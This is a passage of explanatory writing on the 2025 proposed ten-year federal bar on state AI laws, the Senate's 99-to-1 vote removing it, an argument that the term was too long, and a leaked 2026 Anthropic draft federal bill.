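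Opponents, including 40 state attorneys general, objected that Congress had no federal law to replace the state ones. Anthropic's Amodei called the ban too blunt in The New York Times that June. He expected AI to change the world fundamentally within two years, and wrote that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would have cut the term of the bar from ten years to five, then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar from the bill. The margin was wide partly because senators had different objections, including the threat to state laws that protect children and musicians, so the vote does not show that 99 of them thought ten years was too long.

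The worst part of the proposed bar on state AI regulation was its ten-year length. A similar bar passed in July 2015 would have lasted until July 2025, after the release of ChatGPT, and Congress could not have known in 2015 what it was preventing states from regulating. If the 2025 version had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035. Some supporters presented the bar as a pause that would give Congress time to write a national law, but a ten-year pause would have removed most of the pressure to write one. A bar that ended after two years, or as soon as Congress passed its own standard, would have served that purpose better.

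The dispute returned in October 2026, when a draft federal AI bill from Anthropic leaked. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but it would have replaced them with federal rules. Safety advocates were angry about how hard the bill would make it to stop a dangerous model, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Congress has not passed a national standard, so developers still have to be ready for New York's and Illinois's laws in January.
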